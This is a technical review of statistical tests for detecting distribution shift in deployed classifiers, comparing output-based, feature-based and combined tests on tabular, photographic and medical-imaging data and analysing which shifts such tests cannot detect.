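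### On tables, testing the inputs worked better

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared the tests on their 21 tabular datasets, which have between 5 and 370 columns. They trained a random forest on 1,000 rows of each dataset, then drew reference sets and deployment windows of 10 to 2,000 rows from the rest. The soft-score and hard-label tests used the forest's outputs. Two other tests used the columns directly: a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column, with the Bonferroni correction, and a domain classifier, here a second random forest.

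The researchers simulated ten shifts, which fall into four groups:

- changes in class frequencies, where they removed 25% or 40% of the largest class, or kept only one minority class
- small or medium random noise in some of the columns
- adversarial changes, which alter a row slightly until the forest changes its prediction
- selection bias, where some rows were more likely than others to enter the window, or where rows interpolated between existing ones replaced half of it

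The table averages the published detection rates within each group, for 1,000 rows per sample:

| Shifts | Soft-score test | Test on each column | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies (2) | 42% | 33% | 23% |
| Random noise (2) | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes (2) | 47% | 60% | 56% |
| Selection bias (4) | 37% | 73% | 70% |
| All ten | 48% | 67% | 64% |

The soft-score test performed best only on shifts in class frequencies, the kind that Lipton and colleagues designed it for. Selection bias accounts for about three quarters of its overall deficit against the column tests. When half of the window consisted of interpolated rows, the column tests and the domain classifier detected the shift in every dataset, while the soft-score test detected it in 57% of them. The hard-label test did much worse than the other tests, with results that imply an average detection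 rate of about 20%.

Even the soft-score test detected the removal of rows from the largest class only 23% of the time, compared with 11% for the column tests and 0% for the domain classifier. Many of these shifts were too small to detect reliably. If 5% of rows belong to the minority class, removing a quarter of the majority raises that share to only 6.6%. With two classes and 1,000 rows per sample, the critical gap is 6.6 percentage points, so a rise of 1.6 points will nearly always go undetected.

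All the rates are probably lower than they would be in other studies, because the researchers averaged the p-values from five runs before comparing them with the cut-off. For example, if four runs gave 0.001 and one gave 0.3, the average would be 0.061, which counts as a miss even though four runs would have raised an alarm. The random forests also put the soft-score test at a disadvantage because they produce tied scores, which make its p-values too large.

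But the column tests have an advantage on tables. A column such as age means the same thing in every row, so if the ages change, one of the tests compares exactly the numbers that changed. A pixel has no fixed meaning, because the object in a photograph can be anywhere in the frame. This may be why testing raw inputs did so much better here than in the image benchmark.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues including Rabanser, also found that the scores miss changes that other tests detect. The researchers studied TabPFN and TabICL, two neural networks that learn from millions of artificial tables and can then classify the rows of a new table without further training. Of the 14 datasets, seven were ordinary tables and seven were images or text that a pretrained network had turned into columns of numbers. Each window had only 128 cases, and the researchers set the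 alarm thresholds to give 5% false alarms.

Averaged over the 14 shifts, the test on softmax scores raised an alarm in 70% of runs, the corresponding test on embeddings in 77%, and an MMD test in 89%. Most of the difference came from shifts that barely affected accuracy:

| Test | Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points | Smaller fall, or a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | 88% | 53% |
| Embeddings | 90% | 63% |
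| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Largest softmax score only | 95% | 55% |

Nguyen and colleagues want to detect failing models, so they count alarms in the last column as errors. Those alarms are correct if the goal is to detect any change in the data, and MMD is clearly the most sensitive of the four at that.

The last row is more encouraging for tests on a model's outputs. Testing only the largest softmax score detected more of the harmful shifts than testing the score for every class, and it raised alarms on the other shifts at almost the same rate. It can't replace the soft-score test, though, because an outbreak can leave the distribution of the largest scores unchanged.

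### On photographs, it depended on the features

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, ran the comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used three pretrained networks, a reference set of 49,000 images, and windows of 10 to 1,000 images drawn from another 1,000. The shifts, none of which changed only the class frequencies, were random noise, rotation, zooming out, two kinds of adversarial change, and two collections of photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers.

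Their own method, coverage-based detection, uses only the network's confidence. They measure this by how unevenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. The method works in three steps:

1. Choose ten confidence thresholds, so that known shares of the reference images lie above them. For example, 40% of normal images might lie above one threshold and 90% above another.
2. For each threshold, calculate a lower bound on that share that should hold with 99% probability if the data don't change.
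3. For each new window, add up how far the observed shares fall below their bounds, and use a t-test to check whether the total is greater than zero.

In the paper's example, with a window of 1,000 images from one of the difficult collections, the share above the 90% threshold stayed within its bound, and the largest shortfall was near the 40% threshold. The shift had therefore reduced the number of very confident predictions much more than it increased the number of very doubtful ones.

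The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a test gives a shifted window a higher score than an unshifted one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%. The table averages their results over the three networks:

| Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax scores | 65% | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| KS on embeddings | 68% | 80% | 76% | 83% |
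| MMD on softmax scores | 62% | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| MMD on embeddings | 68% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| t-test on the largest softmax score | 60% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| Coverage-based detection | 82% | 94% | 94% | 99% |

The soft-score test (first row) was the best of the four standard tests with 20 or more images. Coverage-based detection outperformed it on small windows, but that lead had disappeared by 1,000 images.

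AUROC can make a test look more usable than it is. At a 5% false-alarm rate with windows of 100 images, the soft-score test with the ResNet50 network misses 29% of the shifted windows and coverage-based detection misses 20%. With windows of 1,000 images, both miss 0.9%. AUROC also compares shifted windows directly with unshifted ones, so an unnecessarily strict Bonferroni cut-off doesn't lower a test's AUROC. With 1,000 classes, such a cut-off could matter a great deal in practice.

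The comparison puts MMD at a disadvantage against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. MMD is so slow on large samples that Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave it at most 1,000 reference images, while the other tests used all 49,000. The results for embeddings are also odd, because they hardly improve as the window grows from 50 to 1,000 images, although a larger window should give a test more power.

The difference in speed was much larger than the difference in detection. With a million artificial reference cases and a window of ten images, coverage-based detection took about 0.0005 seconds and the soft-score test took 97 seconds. The researchers conclude that the soft-score test is too slow for real use, but that seems too strong, since a hospital that runs a weekly check can wait 97 seconds. It could also avoid most of the delay by sorting the reference scores once and storing them.

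The version of coverage-based detection tested here checks only for falls in confidence. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe a version with upper bounds. That version would be needed for inputs like the bobcats in Sun and Lampert's experiments, for which the networks' confidence was higher than usual.

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) found that a network's internal features can be a good basis for detecting shifts, despite the weak results for embeddings. Its comparison was more tightly controlled because it changed only the numbers that went into the tests, and kept the classifier, the number of Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the Bonferroni correction the same.

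MAGDiff collects the signals in one layer of a neural network into a matrix for each image. Each signal is an incoming activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. MAGDiff then measures the distance between this matrix and the average matrix for each class, calculated from 1,000 training images per class. With ten classes, each image gets ten distances, which replace its ten softmax scores. The method needs no new model, but it doesn't treat the classifier as a black box because it needs access to the network's weights and labelled training images.

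The researchers added noise, blur or geometric changes such as rotation to five image collections, at six strengths. Averaged over all settings, MAGDiff had a power of 41% with 100 images, and the test on softmax scores had 25%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80% and 59%. The largest gap they report is for blurred MNIST digits. When they blurred half of the digits at the highest strength, MAGDiff detected the shift in 92% of windows of 100 images, and the softmax test detected it in 5%.

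MAGDiff's advantage depended on which layer it used. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, MAGDiff scored 45% with the last layer, compared with 46% for the softmax scores. Moving two layers further from the output raised MAGDiff's score to 54%. Each layer can discard information that the classifier doesn't need for its task, and some of that information may show that the images have changed.

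For label shift, Arnal and colleagues found no improvement over the softmax scores, as the theory predicts.

One likely reason for the conflict over internal features is that an embedding has hundreds of coordinates or more. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested each coordinate separately, so a small change spread over many of them might not be detectable in any one. MAGDiff first reduces a whole layer to ten distances. This explanation is still a guess, because the two studies also used different shifts and networks. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) doesn't resolve the conflict, because it runs two-sample tests only on features from just before the classification layer, not on softmax scores.

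### Changes in patients and scanners

Medical images are a harder test because a hospital's patients can change without any image looking unusual. Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients and a classifier that sorts the images into five grades of diabetic retinopathy. In each simulated shift, the deployment window contained only one group from the reference data: patients with other eye diseases, images of merely adequate quality, women, or members of one ethnic group.

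The study compared the soft-score test, called MUKS, with a domain classifier and a deep kernel test, a form of MMD in which a neural network learns the kernel from examples of both samples. The domain classifier did best overall. When trained on 500 images from each sample and tested on another 500, it detected every shift to patients with other eye diseases and every shift to lower-quality images.

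The soft-score test matched the domain classifier at detecting a shift involving other eye diseases, and it detected that shift every time even with 100 images. It needed only about 50 images to detect photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret, which were absent from the reference set. But it was more likely than the domain classifier to miss a mild increase in low-quality images, and it failed to detect two of the subgroup shifts.

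The domain classifier detected two shifts that the soft-score and deep kernel tests missed. The first was a shift to Latin American patients only. They already made up about 69% of the training data, so removing everyone else changed the mix less than a shift to any other ethnic group would. The domain classifier detected this shift almost every time after training on 2,000 images per sample. The second was a shift to women only, which it detected in 79% of runs after training on 30,000 images per sample. With 1,000 training images, it raised an alarm in 4% of runs, no more than the false-alarm rate.

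Koch and colleagues suggest that the soft-score test had weaker results because the Bonferroni correction is conservative and because the test can detect only shifts that change the classifier's predictions. The second reason fits the results better. The classifier had the same sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.98) on Latin American patients and on women as on the whole test set. A shift to other eye diseases, which the test detected easily, raised sensitivity to 0.82.

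The comparison also gave the domain classifier many more images. For the shift to women, it had 30,000 training images in addition to the 500 that both it and the soft-score test used. If the soft-score test had also received 30,500 images per sample, it could have used all of them for the comparison, and its critical gap for five classes would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.013. The experiment doesn't show whether that would have been enough to detect the shift. The soft-score test was also the only one of the three that needed no deployment images for training.

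The domain classifier succeeded here despite its poor results in the 2018 benchmark, partly because of the extra training images. Koch and colleagues also compared the classifier's average outputs on the two samples, which keeps information about its confidence, whereas Rabanser and colleagues counted only right and wrong answers. Performance also depended on the network. For the shift in image quality, a ResNet-50 detected 100% of shifts with 500 test images and a ResNet-18 detected 99%, but a shallow network with four convolutional layers detected only 18%.

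Roschewitz and colleagues compared the soft-score test with feature tests that, like the soft-score test, need no training on deployment data. A feature test passes each image through an existing network, reduces the resulting embedding to 32 numbers with PCA, and applies MMD. The researchers tried several networks:

- the medical classifier itself
- a network that had learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet
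- self-supervised networks, which had learned from ImageNet photographs or medical images without using any labels
- a network with random weights

One comparison used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with 200 repetitions of each shift. The results depended on the kind of shift. When the frequency of disease changed, the soft-score test did significantly better than all the feature tests, which on average detected less than half of these shifts even with 1,000 images.

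When the patients or scanners changed, the order reversed, and the soft-score test did worse than tests on self-supervised features. The soft-score test detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, no better than its false-alarm rate. A test on self-supervised features detected 85% of them on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. With 250 mammography exams of four images each, the soft-score test detected 25% of scanner changes, while every feature test except the one with random weights detected at least 80%.

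A short calculation shows why the soft-score test was so poor at detecting changes in the proportion of women. In one experiment, the proportion fell from 51% to 25%. If the distribution of pneumonia scores stays the same within each sex, the gap between the old and new score curves is 0.26 times the gap between the women's and men's curves. With two classes, 2,000 reference images and 1,000 new ones, the gap between the old and new curves must exceed 0.057 for the test to report a shift. The test would therefore usually detect the change only if the women's and men's curves were more than about 0.22 apart, and a pneumonia classifier is unlikely to score the sexes that differently.

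Features detect the same shift in patient sex more easily because they describe the whole chest, and men's and women's chests differ visibly. Their retinas look alike, which is probably why a domain classifier needed tens of thousands of retinal photographs to detect a shift in sex, while feature tests needed only a few hundred X-rays.

Detection also depended on the type of features. When the share of women in one chest X-ray collection fell from 44% to 25%, tests using features from either the medical classifier or the ImageNet classifier missed the change, even with large windows. A network trained with labels learns features that separate the classes and can discard other information. A self-supervised network trains without labels, so it keeps more of an image's general appearance. In some experiments, self-supervised networks trained on ordinary photographs did better than those trained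 on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

The soft-score test can detect some changes of scanner. In the published version of the study, Roschewitz and colleagues report its average detection rate over three shifts in a Spanish collection of chest X-rays: one in disease frequency, one in the proportion of women and one in scanners. With 1,000 images, the average was 60%. The test detected almost none of the shifts in the proportion of women, so even if it detected every shift in disease frequency, it must have detected about three quarters or more of the scanner shifts.

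### Do combined tests detect more?

Tests on outputs and tests on inputs detect different shifts, so an obvious remedy is to run both. Roschewitz and colleagues call their combination "Duo". It runs the soft-score test, which gives one p-value per class, and an MMD test on self-supervised features, which gives one more. With K classes, Duo raises an alarm if the smallest of the K + 1 p-values is below α/(K + 1).

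The extra test allows Duo to detect shifts that the soft-score test almost never would, and it makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests only slightly less sensitive. With two classes, the cut-off for each p-value falls from 0.025 to 0.017, which raises the tests' critical gap by less than 5%. About 9% more cases would make up for this.

With 1,000 Spanish X-rays, the feature test detected 65% of the shifts in disease frequency and all of the shifts in scanners and in the proportion of women, an average of 88% across the three kinds of shift. Duo averaged close to 100%. In the longer version of the study, its detection rate at 1,000 images was above 80% for nearly every shift across all the collections.

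Duo's false-alarm rate was near 5% except on mammograms, where both Duo and the soft-score test raised somewhat more false alarms than they should. The excess may arise because each exam contributed four images of the same patient. The standard p-values assume independent cases, so four similar images count as more evidence than they are. The MMD test avoided this problem because the researchers kept each exam's images together when they shuffled the data. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to small, unbalanced windows, but the repeated images are a likelier cause because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows for chance differences between small samples, whether or not the classes are balanced.

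Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt had already found a similar benefit on tables. They combined the soft-score test with the tests on each column, again using the Bonferroni correction, and fitted the alarm threshold to each dataset. With 1,000 rows per sample, the combination detected 75% of the shifts on average, compared with 67% for the column tests and 48% for the soft-score test. The gains were largest where the column tests were weak:

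| Shift | Soft-score test | Test on each column | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 34% |
| Only one minority class kept | 60% | 55% | 73% |
| One of the two adversarial methods | 72% | 77% | 98% |
| Rows far from the average made rarer | 4% | 20% | 34% |

Some of this gain came from the combinations' fitted thresholds, because the single tests in the table used ordinary ones. In the last row, the combination detected more shifts than the two single tests added together, which couldn't happen if it only added their alarms. In the study's rankings, fitted thresholds helped both single tests and combinations, but the averages in the table don't separate the effect of fitting thresholds from that of combining tests.

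Adding the forest's predictions to the domain classifier doesn't necessarily help. When Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt included them as extra columns, overall accuracy with 1,000 rows, which also counts cases without a shift, was 63%, compared with 66% without the predictions. This was even though the version with predictions had the benefit of fitted thresholds. The forest computes its predictions from the same columns that the domain classifier already uses, so they add no new information and can only make some changes easier to find.

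Arnal and colleagues also saw little benefit from testing MAGDiff's ten distances and the ten softmax scores together. They attribute this to the Bonferroni correction, but going from ten tests to twenty reduces power only about as much as losing a tenth of the cases. The softmax scores may instead have detected little that MAGDiff missed, because the main experiments contained only noise, blur and geometric changes, for which MAGDiff was already the better test.

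### Why did the rankings differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of shifts. A benchmark's average depends on how many shifts of each kind it contains, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs in practice. If Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt had simulated only changes in class frequencies, the soft-score test would have come first on tables. The results on the Spanish X-rays also depend on the mix, since two of the three shifts involved patients or scanners. The 2018 benchmark contained no changes in patient groups or scanners, and half of its shifts rotated, moved or enlarged the images, which tends to disturb a classifier's predictions.

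The competing methods also improved after 2018. That year, the soft-score test was compared with PCA, random projections and small autoencoders, which all did about equally well. The feature tests that later beat it on medical images used large networks trained on far more varied data. The encoder made more difference than the statistical test. When the same MMD test was run on the same mammograms, an encoder with random weights and a self-supervised one gave very different results.

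A less obvious reason may be the number of classes. A pneumonia classifier's two softmax scores contain only one independent number, so a change in the patients goes undetected unless it affects that number. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives 999 independent numbers. Damage to a photograph of a dog may shift probability from one breed to another, or from dogs to cats, and either shift would change the scores.

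This would fit the results. The soft-score test did well with ten classes in 2018 and with 1,000 on ImageNet. It did worse on the chest X-rays, which have two classes, and on the tables, most of which also have two. Results for the five-class retinal classifier were mixed. But these studies differ in many other ways, and none changed the number of classes while keeping the images and shifts the same. A simple experiment would be to train one classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object and another to sort the same photographs into "animal" and "not animal", then run the soft-score test on both under the same shifts.

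## Which shifts can the test not see?

In these comparisons, the test missed some shifts because the windows contained too few cases, but it would have missed others with any number of cases. A hospital needs to know which kind of miss it faces, because waiting for more X-rays helps only with the first.

### The general rule

A test on a classifier's outputs can't detect a shift that leaves the distribution of those outputs unchanged. The reference and recent outputs are then samples from the same distribution, so the test raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however large the samples are.

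A neural network turns an image into an embedding, the embedding into scores and the scores into a predicted label. Each step can lose information and no later step can restore it. A shift that leaves the scores unchanged is therefore also hidden from the hard-label test, while the reverse isn't true. (The swap between two kinds of pneumonia that a classifier never tells apart is an example of a shift hidden only from the labels.)

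Most shifts are partly hidden. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, splits any shift into two parts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the old and new data:

D(inputs) = D(outputs) + average D(inputs that share the same output).

A test on the outputs can detect the first term on the right but not the second. The paper is about monitors that check cases one at a time using a single score, but the equation holds for any output that a fixed classifier computes.

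For example, suppose children go from 10% of a clinic's patients to 50%, and X-rays within each age group look the same as before. Children's chests are easy to recognise, so the whole shift is visible in the images, whose divergence is 0.37. If the classifier flags 12.5% of both adults and children, the divergence of the predicted labels is zero. If it flags 25% of children and still 12.5% of adults, the overall flag rate rises from 13.75% to 18.75%, and the divergence of the labels is 0.009. A test on the labels can then detect the shift, but the labels lose about 98% of the divergence in the images.

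No part of the shift is hidden from the test if the classifier's outputs determine the likelihood ratio between the old and new data, as true class probabilities do for label shift.

The cases below differ in whether more data would help and in what else a tester would have to measure:

| What changes | Would more cases help? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct labels | No | True labels for some recent cases |
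| Features that the classifier ignores | No, if the outputs stay exactly the same | A test on embeddings or inputs |
| Two things that cancel out in the flag rate | Not with the hard-label test | Sometimes the soft scores, otherwise true labels for unflagged cases |
| How the scores for different classes go together | Not with separate tests for each class | A joint test on the score vectors |
| A small share of the cases | Yes | More cases, separate tests for each group, or outlier detection |

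A disease absent from the reference data can fall into any of these categories, because Lipton and colleagues' theory excludes new classes and so doesn't predict how the classifier will score them.

### When only the correct labels change

Suppose a hospital adopts a new grading scale for an eye disease, and a fifth of the images that used to count as mild now count as moderate. The patients and the camera are the same, so the images have the same distribution as before. This is concept shift with unchanged inputs, and no test without labels can detect it, because such a test uses only the images.

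The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and the correct label for every dog becomes "cat". A classifier that was always right is now always wrong, but its outputs haven't changed.

Label shift also changes how labels relate to inputs, but the test can detect it because it changes the mix of inputs too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the same distinction. Without labels, a tester can detect a change in the inputs, with or without concept shift, but not concept shift alone.

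When the inputs and their relation to the labels both change, any alarm comes only from the change in the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, showed this with 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then monitored it for the next ten years with four measures based on the inputs and the model's scores. One scenario added random noise to the borrowers' financial details, and a second added the same noise and also flipped up to 20% of the labels. All four measures were identical in the two scenarios in every year. A third scenario flipped up to 25% of the labels and left the inputs alone, and the measures were the same as with no change.

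The result had to be zero, because none of the four measures uses the labels. Solozobov presents the experiment as a check that no label information had leaked into the software, and it's best read that way. But it also shows that a large alarm doesn't indicate how much the labels have changed.

Label-free monitoring can still be useful for concept shift if the inputs usually change at the same time. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this as the assumption behind such methods. The assumption is plausible for loans, because a recession changes both who applies and who defaults. A new grading scale is a much less plausible case, because changes in the patients are not the reason for adopting one.

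The remedy is to get true labels for some recent cases, and detecting a large change takes only a few. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and a quarter of the true labels then flip at random, its accuracy falls to 70%. A hospital could label 25 recent cases and raise an alarm if the classifier got six or more wrong. This rule has a false-alarm rate of about 3% and detects the change about 81% of the time. Small changes require many more labels, about 1,900 to detect a fall from 90% to 88% with the same power.

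Solozobov recommends periodic audits with labels, but how quickly an audit can work depends on how long the labels take to get. A radiologist can label last week's images this week, but a lender usually has to wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a loan will default, according to Solozobov.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

A classifier's scores depend only on the information it uses to separate its classes. This is probably why the soft-score test missed changes in patients' sex and ethnicity, and some changes of scanner. Those shifts may still have altered the scores slightly, but in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes that left a classifier's outputs completely unchanged.

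They worked with the last layer of a neural network, which turns the embedding h into raw outputs called logits:

z = Wh + b.

Each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one logit, and b holds a constant for each logit. Another function turns the logits into scores, so if the logits don't change, neither do the scores.

A direction v is in the null space of W if Wv = 0. Moving an embedding in such a direction changes none of the outputs. There are usually many of these directions, because an embedding has far more numbers than the classifier has outputs. To find one, the researchers started with a direction v and removed the part that affects the outputs:

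v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv.

Here Wv is the change in the logits that v would cause. The whole term after the minus sign is the shortest movement that would cause the same change. Subtracting it leaves a movement that causes none. (The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which does the job of an inverse even if some outputs duplicate others.)

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers and the only logit is their sum, so W = (1, 1). For v = (1, 0), Wv is 1 and WWᵀ is 2, so the part to remove is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves (0.5, −0.5). Adding any multiple of this vector to an embedding changes the two numbers by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum, the logit, stays the same.

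Badea and colleagues did this with two published chest X-ray classifiers, with 1,024-number embeddings and 18 outputs in the last layer. Seven of the 18 outputs had weights of practically zero, which left 1,013 independent directions that no output depended on. They took the direction in which the reference embeddings varied most, projected it into this null space and shifted the embeddings along it. They tested shifts of a quarter, a half and the whole of an embedding's typical distance from the average on each classifier, for six experiments in total.

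No output changed by more than 4.09 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. With 200 images in each sample, an MMD test on the embeddings, reduced to 64 numbers by PCA, raised an alarm in all six experiments, while an MMD test on the logits for five diseases raised none. With two other kinds of network, the embedding test again detected six out of six and the logit test none. The study did not include the soft-score test, but it would have done no better, because it would have compared identical scores.

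The researchers altered the embeddings directly, so the experiment doesn't show that any real X-ray would produce such embeddings. They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the embeddings, measured by squared length, lay in directions that the five disease outputs ignore. The other 13% lay in directions that affect those outputs, compared with only 0.5% for a change in a random direction, so image damage tends to affect what the classifier uses. The logit test detected 52% of these image alterations, and the embedding test detected 97%.

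So a test on embeddings is a natural addition to the test on outputs, but it can't replace it. When Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings in a direction that the 64 retained numbers don't capture, the embedding test missed all six changes. In the two additional networks, they also made six small shifts to the outputs. The logit test detected the four larger ones, and the embedding test detected none. Those shifts were in principle detectable from the embeddings, but they were small compared with the ordinary variation between X-rays.

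### Changes that cancel out

As an earlier example showed, an outbreak of mild pneumonia can leave the flag rate unchanged. Suppose pneumonia rises from 10% to 15% of patients while the classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to about 0.63. Its specificity stays at 0.9. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged, with pneumonia | 90 | 95 |
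| Flagged, without pneumonia | 90 | 85 |
| All flagged patients | 180 | 180 |
| Missed pneumonia cases | 10 | 55 |

The flag rate is 18% both times, although the classifier now misses more than five times as many patients.

The soft-score test can detect the outbreak if the missed patients have unusual scores. Suppose they all score between 0.3 and 0.5 for pneumonia in both periods, as do 4% of healthy patients. The number of patients in that range then rises from 46 to 89 per 1,000. The largest gap between the old and new score curves is 0.043, at a score of 0.3. With 1,000 X-rays per sample, the critical gap for two classes is 0.066, so the test will usually miss the outbreak. With 5,000, it is 0.030, so the test will usually detect the outbreak.

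But the scores can also cancel out completely. Write H for the distribution of healthy patients' scores, and S and S′ for the distributions of sick patients' scores before and after. All patients together have the same distribution as before if

0.90 H + 0.10 S = 0.85 H + 0.15 S′,

which means that S′ = ⅓ H + ⅔ S. In other words, two thirds of the sick patients get the same scores as sick patients used to, and one third get the scores of healthy people. Their sensitivity is then ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 0.9, or 0.63, exactly as in the table.

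This is plausible. It would happen if the outbreak's 50 extra patients had an early form of pneumonia that doesn't show up on an X-ray. If their images are the same as those of healthy patients, this is concept shift with unchanged inputs, and only labels can reveal it.

If the hospital labels only the flagged patients, the classifier will appear to have improved slightly, because the share of them who have pneumonia rises from 50% to 53%. But a random sample of 100 unflagged patients would contain about seven missed cases during the outbreak, up from about one before it.

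Changes in the inputs can also cancel out. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two independent inputs, the first evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, their sum has the same distribution, so the predictions don't reveal the change.

Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered each prediction. In this example, the first input's average contribution rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1. But a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input would detect the swap just as easily, without any explanation method.

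### Changes in how the scores go together

The soft-score test looks at one class at a time, so it can miss a change in how the scores for different classes combine. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives only three score vectors, all equally common, and a shift replaces them with three others:

| Predicted class | Scores for A, B, C before | Scores for A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
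| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| C | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

The scores for class A are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in equal shares both before and after the shift, and the same is true of B and C. All three Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests therefore compare identical distributions. The hard-label test can't detect the shift either, because the classifier still predicts each class a third of the time. Yet none of the score vectors seen after the shift occurred before it. If A is healthy, B bacterial pneumonia and C viral pneumonia, the classifier's second choice for a bacterial case has changed from viral pneumonia to healthy.

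MMD can detect this shift because it compares whole vectors. With the kernel that Rabanser and colleagues used, and σ set to 0.62, the distance between vectors in the same column of the table, the average similarity is 0.693 within each sample and 0.690 between the samples. By a large-sample calculation, this small difference is well beyond what chance would produce with 1,000 cases in each sample.

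A simpler solution is to count how often each pair of classes ranks first and second, and compare the counts with a chi-square test. In the example, the old and new pairs don't overlap, so a few dozen cases would be plenty. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and some of the counts may be too small for the chi-square approximation.

Label shift can't cause this problem if the score vectors are calibrated, and the problem can't occur at all with a two-class classifier. MMD on softmax vectors detected far fewer shifts than the soft-score test in the 2018 benchmark, so MMD is probably more useful as an additional test than as a replacement.

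Testing each column separately has the same weakness on other kinds of data. Pullu and colleagues used 20 artificial data streams from five generators, in which the inputs kept their distribution but their relation to the class label changed. They included the true label as a column alongside the inputs. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each column detected no changes from two of the five generators, while MMD and several tests on combinations of columns detected the changes from all five. The rule about concept shift still holds, because these tests had access to the labels, so a change in p(y|x) changed the relationship between observed columns.

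A classifier's outputs can sometimes reveal a change in how the inputs are related that separate tests on each input miss. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, the correlation between two normally distributed inputs rises from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a test on the predictions alone would also detect this shift easily. The model predicts the product of the inputs, and the correlation raises the share of positive products from 50% to 56%, a gap about seven times the critical gap for samples of this size.

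### Changes that affect few cases

If a shift changes a fraction δ of the cases and leaves the rest alone, the new distribution of scores is a mixture, G = (1 − δ)F + δH, where F is the old distribution and H is the distribution for the changed cases. The gap between the curves is then

|G − F| = δ |H − F| ≤ δ,

so it can't exceed δ. When 5% of the cases change, the gap is at most 0.05, which is below the critical gap of 0.077 for ten classes and 1,000 cases per sample.

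This problem, unlike the others, comes from a lack of data. With ten classes and samples of equal size, the critical gap falls to δ, the fraction of cases that change, when each sample has about 6/δ² cases. That is 2,400 cases if 5% of them change, 60,000 if 1% change and 6 million if 0.1% change. At those sizes, the window contains about 6/δ changed cases, or 120, 600 and 6,000 respectively. So the rarer the affected group, the more of its members pass through the system before the test is likely to raise an alarm. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the changed cases have scores completely unlike the rest.

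In the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, the soft-score test detected 54% of shifts at the 10% setting with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. With 10,000 images the critical gap is only about 0.024, so dilution alone can't explain the shifts the test still missed. Many of those shifts, such as weak noise, must have changed the scores too little even in the affected images.

Tests on the inputs can miss shifts too. When Pullu and colleagues rotated, moved and enlarged 10% of the images, the median p-values of their tests on pixels and on random projections stayed above 0.05 at every sample size they tried (up to 10,000 images for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests).

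Outlier detection can need far fewer cases. Suppose an outlier score exceeds some limit for 1% of reference cases and for every changed case. If 1% of recent cases have changed, the share above the limit rises to about 2%. A chi-square test needs about 2,400 cases per sample to detect this rise with 80% power, compared with the 60,000 given earlier. It needs fewer because the share above the limit is normally very small, so it varies little by chance.

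Outlier detection won't help if the affected cases resemble others in the reference set. If the hospital records which scanner or department each image came from, it can test each group separately. Suppose one of 20 scanners develops a fault and produces 50 of the 1,000 images in a window. The gap can't exceed 0.05 in the pooled test, but it can be as large as 1 in a test of that scanner's 50 images against 1,000 older ones from the same machine. The critical gap in the separate test is about 0.31, even after a correction for 20 scanners and ten classes. The fault still has to change the scores a lot to be detected, but images from the healthy scanners no longer dilute its effect.

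### How rare are exact blind spots?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift in the inputs that leaves the tested numbers unchanged. They add that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" outside adversarial settings, but describe this as speculation.

They are probably right about changes that cancel out by accident. The outbreak of mild cases keeps the flag rate at exactly 18% only if sensitivity falls to exactly 0.633. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) makes the same point geometrically with a two-variable example. A shift in the averages escapes detection there only if it lies along one particular line, and a shift in an arbitrary direction almost never would. Along that line, however, even a shift that separates the old and new data into two distinct clusters goes undetected.

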